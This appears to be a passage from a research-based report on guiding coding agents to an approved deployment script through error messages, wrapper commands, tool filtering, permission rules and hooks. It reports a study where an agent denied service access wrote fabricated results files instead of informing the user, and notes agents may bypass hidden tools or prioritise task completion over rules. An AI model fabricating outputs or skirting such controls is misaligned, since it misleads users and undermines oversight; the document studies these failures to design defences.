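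In the closest precedent, Sharma and colleagues' program YUL blocked outdated package versions and named the current one, and agents nearly always switched to it.

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how agents respond to the advice in error messages. They replayed tasks from a public benchmark up to a chosen tool call, made that call fail and varied the error text. Five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, made 15,120 runs. The agents could call only the tools declared for the task and had no terminal. The table gives the share of tasks they completed after three kinds of failure.

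| Error text | Expired login | Missing permission | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause only | 82% | 0% | 5% |
| Cause and a general step, such as "Wait before retrying." | 84% | 28% | 6% |
| Cause and the right tool to call | 84% | 53% | 88% |
| Cause and the wrong tool to call | 81% | 0% | 66% |
| Cause and a step the agent can't take | 45% | 0% | 8% |

Agents usually followed an instruction that named the right tool. When they couldn't carry out the instruction, many gave up even though they had another way to finish the task. For example, when a login had expired, adding "Please run: reddit-mcp-buddy --auth" cut GPT-6 Astra's success rate from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool. GPT-5.5's success rate fell only from 76% to 58%.

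Xu and Wu conclude that agents followed the instructions in the messages, but the results for messages naming the wrong tool don't fully fit that conclusion. Naming the wrong tool barely hurt recovery from an expired login, and it helped with rate limits because agents repeated the failed call anyway. Agents may have ignored the named tool, or tried it and then recovered. When the fault was visible in the agent's own call, such as a missing field, the message made almost no difference.

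These results suggest that the deployment stub should name the exact script rather than just print "deprecated". A coding agent has a terminal, so it can normally follow that advice. If the harness blocks `scripts/release.py`, as it blocked the search tool in Saxton's trial, the agent can't follow it. The agent may then stop, which is the right outcome if it also tells the user.

An agent that is refused access may not tell the user. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave the coding agent Qwen Code six tasks that needed data from a service, and had the service refuse access. The agent still wrote a results file, whose contents it must have made up, in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. They then added a note that retrying wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user what had happened. In all 12 runs with the note, the agent reported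 the refusal and didn't write a results file.

The note arrived as a separate user message, which a stub can't send. But in another experiment, Woo and colleagues added one sentence of guidance to the error message itself, and five of six models chose the right next action more often. All six were open models with at most 35 billion parameters, so a frontier model may need the hint less.

### One command for every deployment

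Agents that lack guidance will probably try `make deploy` or `deploy.sh`, so the team can make those commands lead to the approved procedure. For example, `make deploy ENV=production` could call `scripts/release.py`, `make deploy ENV=staging` could call `tools/quick_deploy.sh`, and `make deploy` without an environment could exit with an error. An agent that never opens the documentation would then still have a good chance of running the right script.

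With the wrapper, the agent chooses an environment instead of a script, and it can still choose wrongly. Requiring it to specify an environment doesn't tell it which one the developer meant. People have to learn the new command, which may hide options they used to set directly. The wrapper can also go out of date, which is how `make deploy` became a problem. If the separate scripts stay visible, agents can still run them directly.

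How commands are packaged can affect agents even when the packaging adds no new abilities. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (Xu, Saghir and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of organizing similar capabilities. In the baseline, agents had only a bash shell. Other versions added simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files, a search tool that took questions in plain language, or a place to record hypotheses or notes. The last version replaced bash with blocks of Python code. Three models each attempted 65 bug fixes ten times with each version, for a total of 11,700 runs.

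The share of bugs fixed was similar throughout, so the more interesting measure is consistency. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *n* attempts, the chance that *k* attempts picked from those *n* all succeeded is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

An agent that succeeds in nine of ten attempts has a success rate of 0.9, but its score for *k* = 9 is only 0.1. The simple file tools were the only version that improved consistency for every model:

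| Model | Score for *k* = 9, bash only | With simple tools | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | −32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | +20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | +20% |

The 4.7-fold gain applies only to Qwen, the weakest model, which started near zero. With the simple tools, its malformed commands fell from 0.96 to 0.01 per attempt and its broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19. The stronger models rarely made such errors with bash. They had also been combining several operations in one command, so the simple tools made them take more steps and use more tokens. Python reduced the average number of steps from 77 to 46 for Qwen, 65 to 47 for Kimi and 80 to 55 for Sonnet, but didn't make any of them more consistent.

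One kind of error increased with the simple tools. Qwen aimed a tool at the wrong target, such as a file that didn't exist, 0.97 times per attempt, compared with 0.52 without them. Xu and colleagues suggest that the stricter tools may just have exposed mistakes that bash let pass. Requiring an `ENV` value could likewise reveal that an agent is unsure of the environment, which a bare script would hide.

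This indirectly supports having a single deployment command, because it suggests that a well-defined command helps a weaker agent avoid errors in running it. It doesn't show that agents would choose that command over an old script, because bash was still available alongside the simple tools and all of the options were approved.

The plain-language search tool may be more relevant to finding the approval. It raised the share of relevant files that agents read by about 5 to 6 percentage points for each model, but the agents also read more irrelevant files. An agent that could ask how the team deploys to production might find `docs/RELEASING.md` more easily than one that searches file names for "deploy".

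### Showing the agent fewer tools

A harness can also hide tools that the current step doesn't need. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, describe each tool by what it requires and produces. A program then finds the shortest sequence of tools that leads to the goal and shows the model only the next tool. If the task is to move a dentist appointment, for example, the model first sees only the tool that finds the event, then only the one that updates it.

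The study tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 4, on 102 invented tasks with 100 tools. Each model did every task under each of six methods for choosing which tools to show, for a total of 2,448 runs.

| Tools shown at each step | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 83% | 1.25 | 24,569 |
| Five best keyword matches | 61% | 2.36 | 4,407 |
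| Ten best keyword matches | 72% | 1.93 | 5,039 |
| Every tool that could run | 65% | 1.98 | 4,354 |
| The whole shortest sequence | 99% | 0.03 | 2,555 |
| The next tool in that sequence | 99% | 0.01 | 2,405 |

Shortening the tool list was therefore not enough, and filtering it by keyword did worse than showing every tool. In the example repository, a keyword filter would probably keep `deploy.sh` and drop `scripts/release.py`.

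The near-perfect results are less surprising given that the model sees only one tool and has almost no choice to make. The program has already chosen that tool, using descriptions that the researchers wrote. The program also doesn't take approval into account. `deploy.sh` and `scripts/release.py` both take a new version and put it into production, so they would tie unless someone recorded which one the team had approved. The filter-and-sample remedy of Blankenstein and colleagues has the same weakness. Hiding declared tools also doesn't stop an agent from using scripts it finds by itself.

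*Looking Is Not Picking* (Chen, 2026) examined whether a model that calls the wrong tool has internally identified the right one, which Babu and Iyer did not. It used 198 tasks in which three small open models chose the wrong tool. Chen measured the attention weight each model gave to each tool's definition. The correct tool had the most weight in 80% of these failures, compared with 21% expected by chance.

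Changing the prompt helped little. Moving the correct tool to the top of the list fixed 18% of the failures, and listing it twice fixed 17%. Increasing the model's attention to the correct definition fixed 91%, although this required knowing in advance which tool was correct. A version without this information raised accuracy from 78.0% to 89.9%, but lowered it by 27 points in a multi-step test.

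The intervention shows that attention affects which tool a model chooses. This makes it more plausible that the models had useful information and failed to act on it, although high attention to a tool's definition doesn't prove that a model knows the tool is right. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers can predict the requested tool from a model's internal state. Shifting that state toward another tool changed the model's choice for 56% to 78% of the tool pairs tested, across eight models.

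If this happens in larger models too, clearer descriptions won't prevent every wrong call, and removing the competing tool may work better. But in Chen's tasks, the correct tool could be determined from the request. A request to "deploy the new version" doesn't identify which script the team approved, so a model that has never seen the approval has no internal knowledge of the correct script to recover.

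### Permission rules and hooks

A permission rule makes the harness allow a command, refuse it or ask the user first. In their study of stale instruction files, Xu and Wu ran Claude Code with rules that allowed commands beginning with `python` or `pytest` and blocked those beginning with `pip`. A team could block `./deploy.sh` the same way.

Codex also has command rules, with separate controls for tools from MCP servers. *Tool-Selection Failures and the Readout Bottleneck*, a practitioner's article, describes a list of enabled tools, a list of disabled tools that the harness applies after the first list, and an approval setting for each tool. For example, a team could let the agent read a database freely but require approval before it writes anything.

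Claude Code can also run a hook before each command. The hook receives the proposed command and can block it, returning a reason to the model that names `scripts/release.py`. The hook can therefore replace a failing stub, leaving `deploy.sh` unchanged for people. Woo and colleagues note that Claude Code also lets a hook add information after a tool call fails.

These restrictions still let people run the old script in their own terminals, which is convenient in an emergency but keeps the old procedure in use. The team has to maintain the rules for each harness its developers use. Approval prompts interrupt people, who may start accepting them without reading them. The rules can also have gaps, so they shouldn't be the only protection for production.

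A stricter option would be to have the production servers accept deployments only from the account that `scripts/release.py` uses. That would block `deploy.sh` no matter who ran it, but it would also remove the emergency route.

### Whether constraints work better than warnings

Safety specialists rank forcing functions above warnings for people because a constraint works even when their attention lapses. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* makes the nearest comparison for coding agents. It gave two agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Flash, written rules, narrower tools or both, and measured 11 kinds of unwanted behavior. One of the narrower tools could change only a single function.

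| Added to the agent | Average rate, smolagents | Average rate, OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.8% | 18.2% |
| Written rules | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Narrower tools | 10.5% | 15.8% |
| Rules and tools chosen for each task | 6.1% | 12.3% |

The order matches the ranking for people, but the test doesn't quite compare a constraint with a warning. The agents kept their general-purpose tools, so the narrower ones were an extra option. The written rules were mostly broad advice, such as to inspect the relevant files first, rather than bans on particular actions. Smolagents also failed to do what the task asked more often with the narrower tools, in 53% of cases compared with 32% without them.

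The researchers also tried Progent, a system that enforces permissions while the agent runs. With it, OpenHands made unnecessary changes to its environment in 12.2% of cases, down from 26.2%, and failed fewer tasks. This is better evidence that a real constraint can help without preventing useful work, though blocking an action will always make it less frequent.

Specific written rules have worked much better than this broad advice, and agents almost always obeyed them in the tests by Zhu and colleagues and by Dhuri. When such a rule is in the agent's context, a constraint can add little. The case for a constraint is stronger when the rule may not load, a summary may omit it, or the agent may put finishing the task ahead of following it.

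The evidence therefore supports only a weaker form of the human-factors ranking for agents. A constraint should be more dependable because it doesn't rely on what the model has read, but its advantage over a specific rule is probably smaller for agents than for people. Constraints also seem to need written guidance to work well. YUL named the version to use, and the agents in Xu and Wu's error-message experiment recovered most reliably when the message named a tool they could call.
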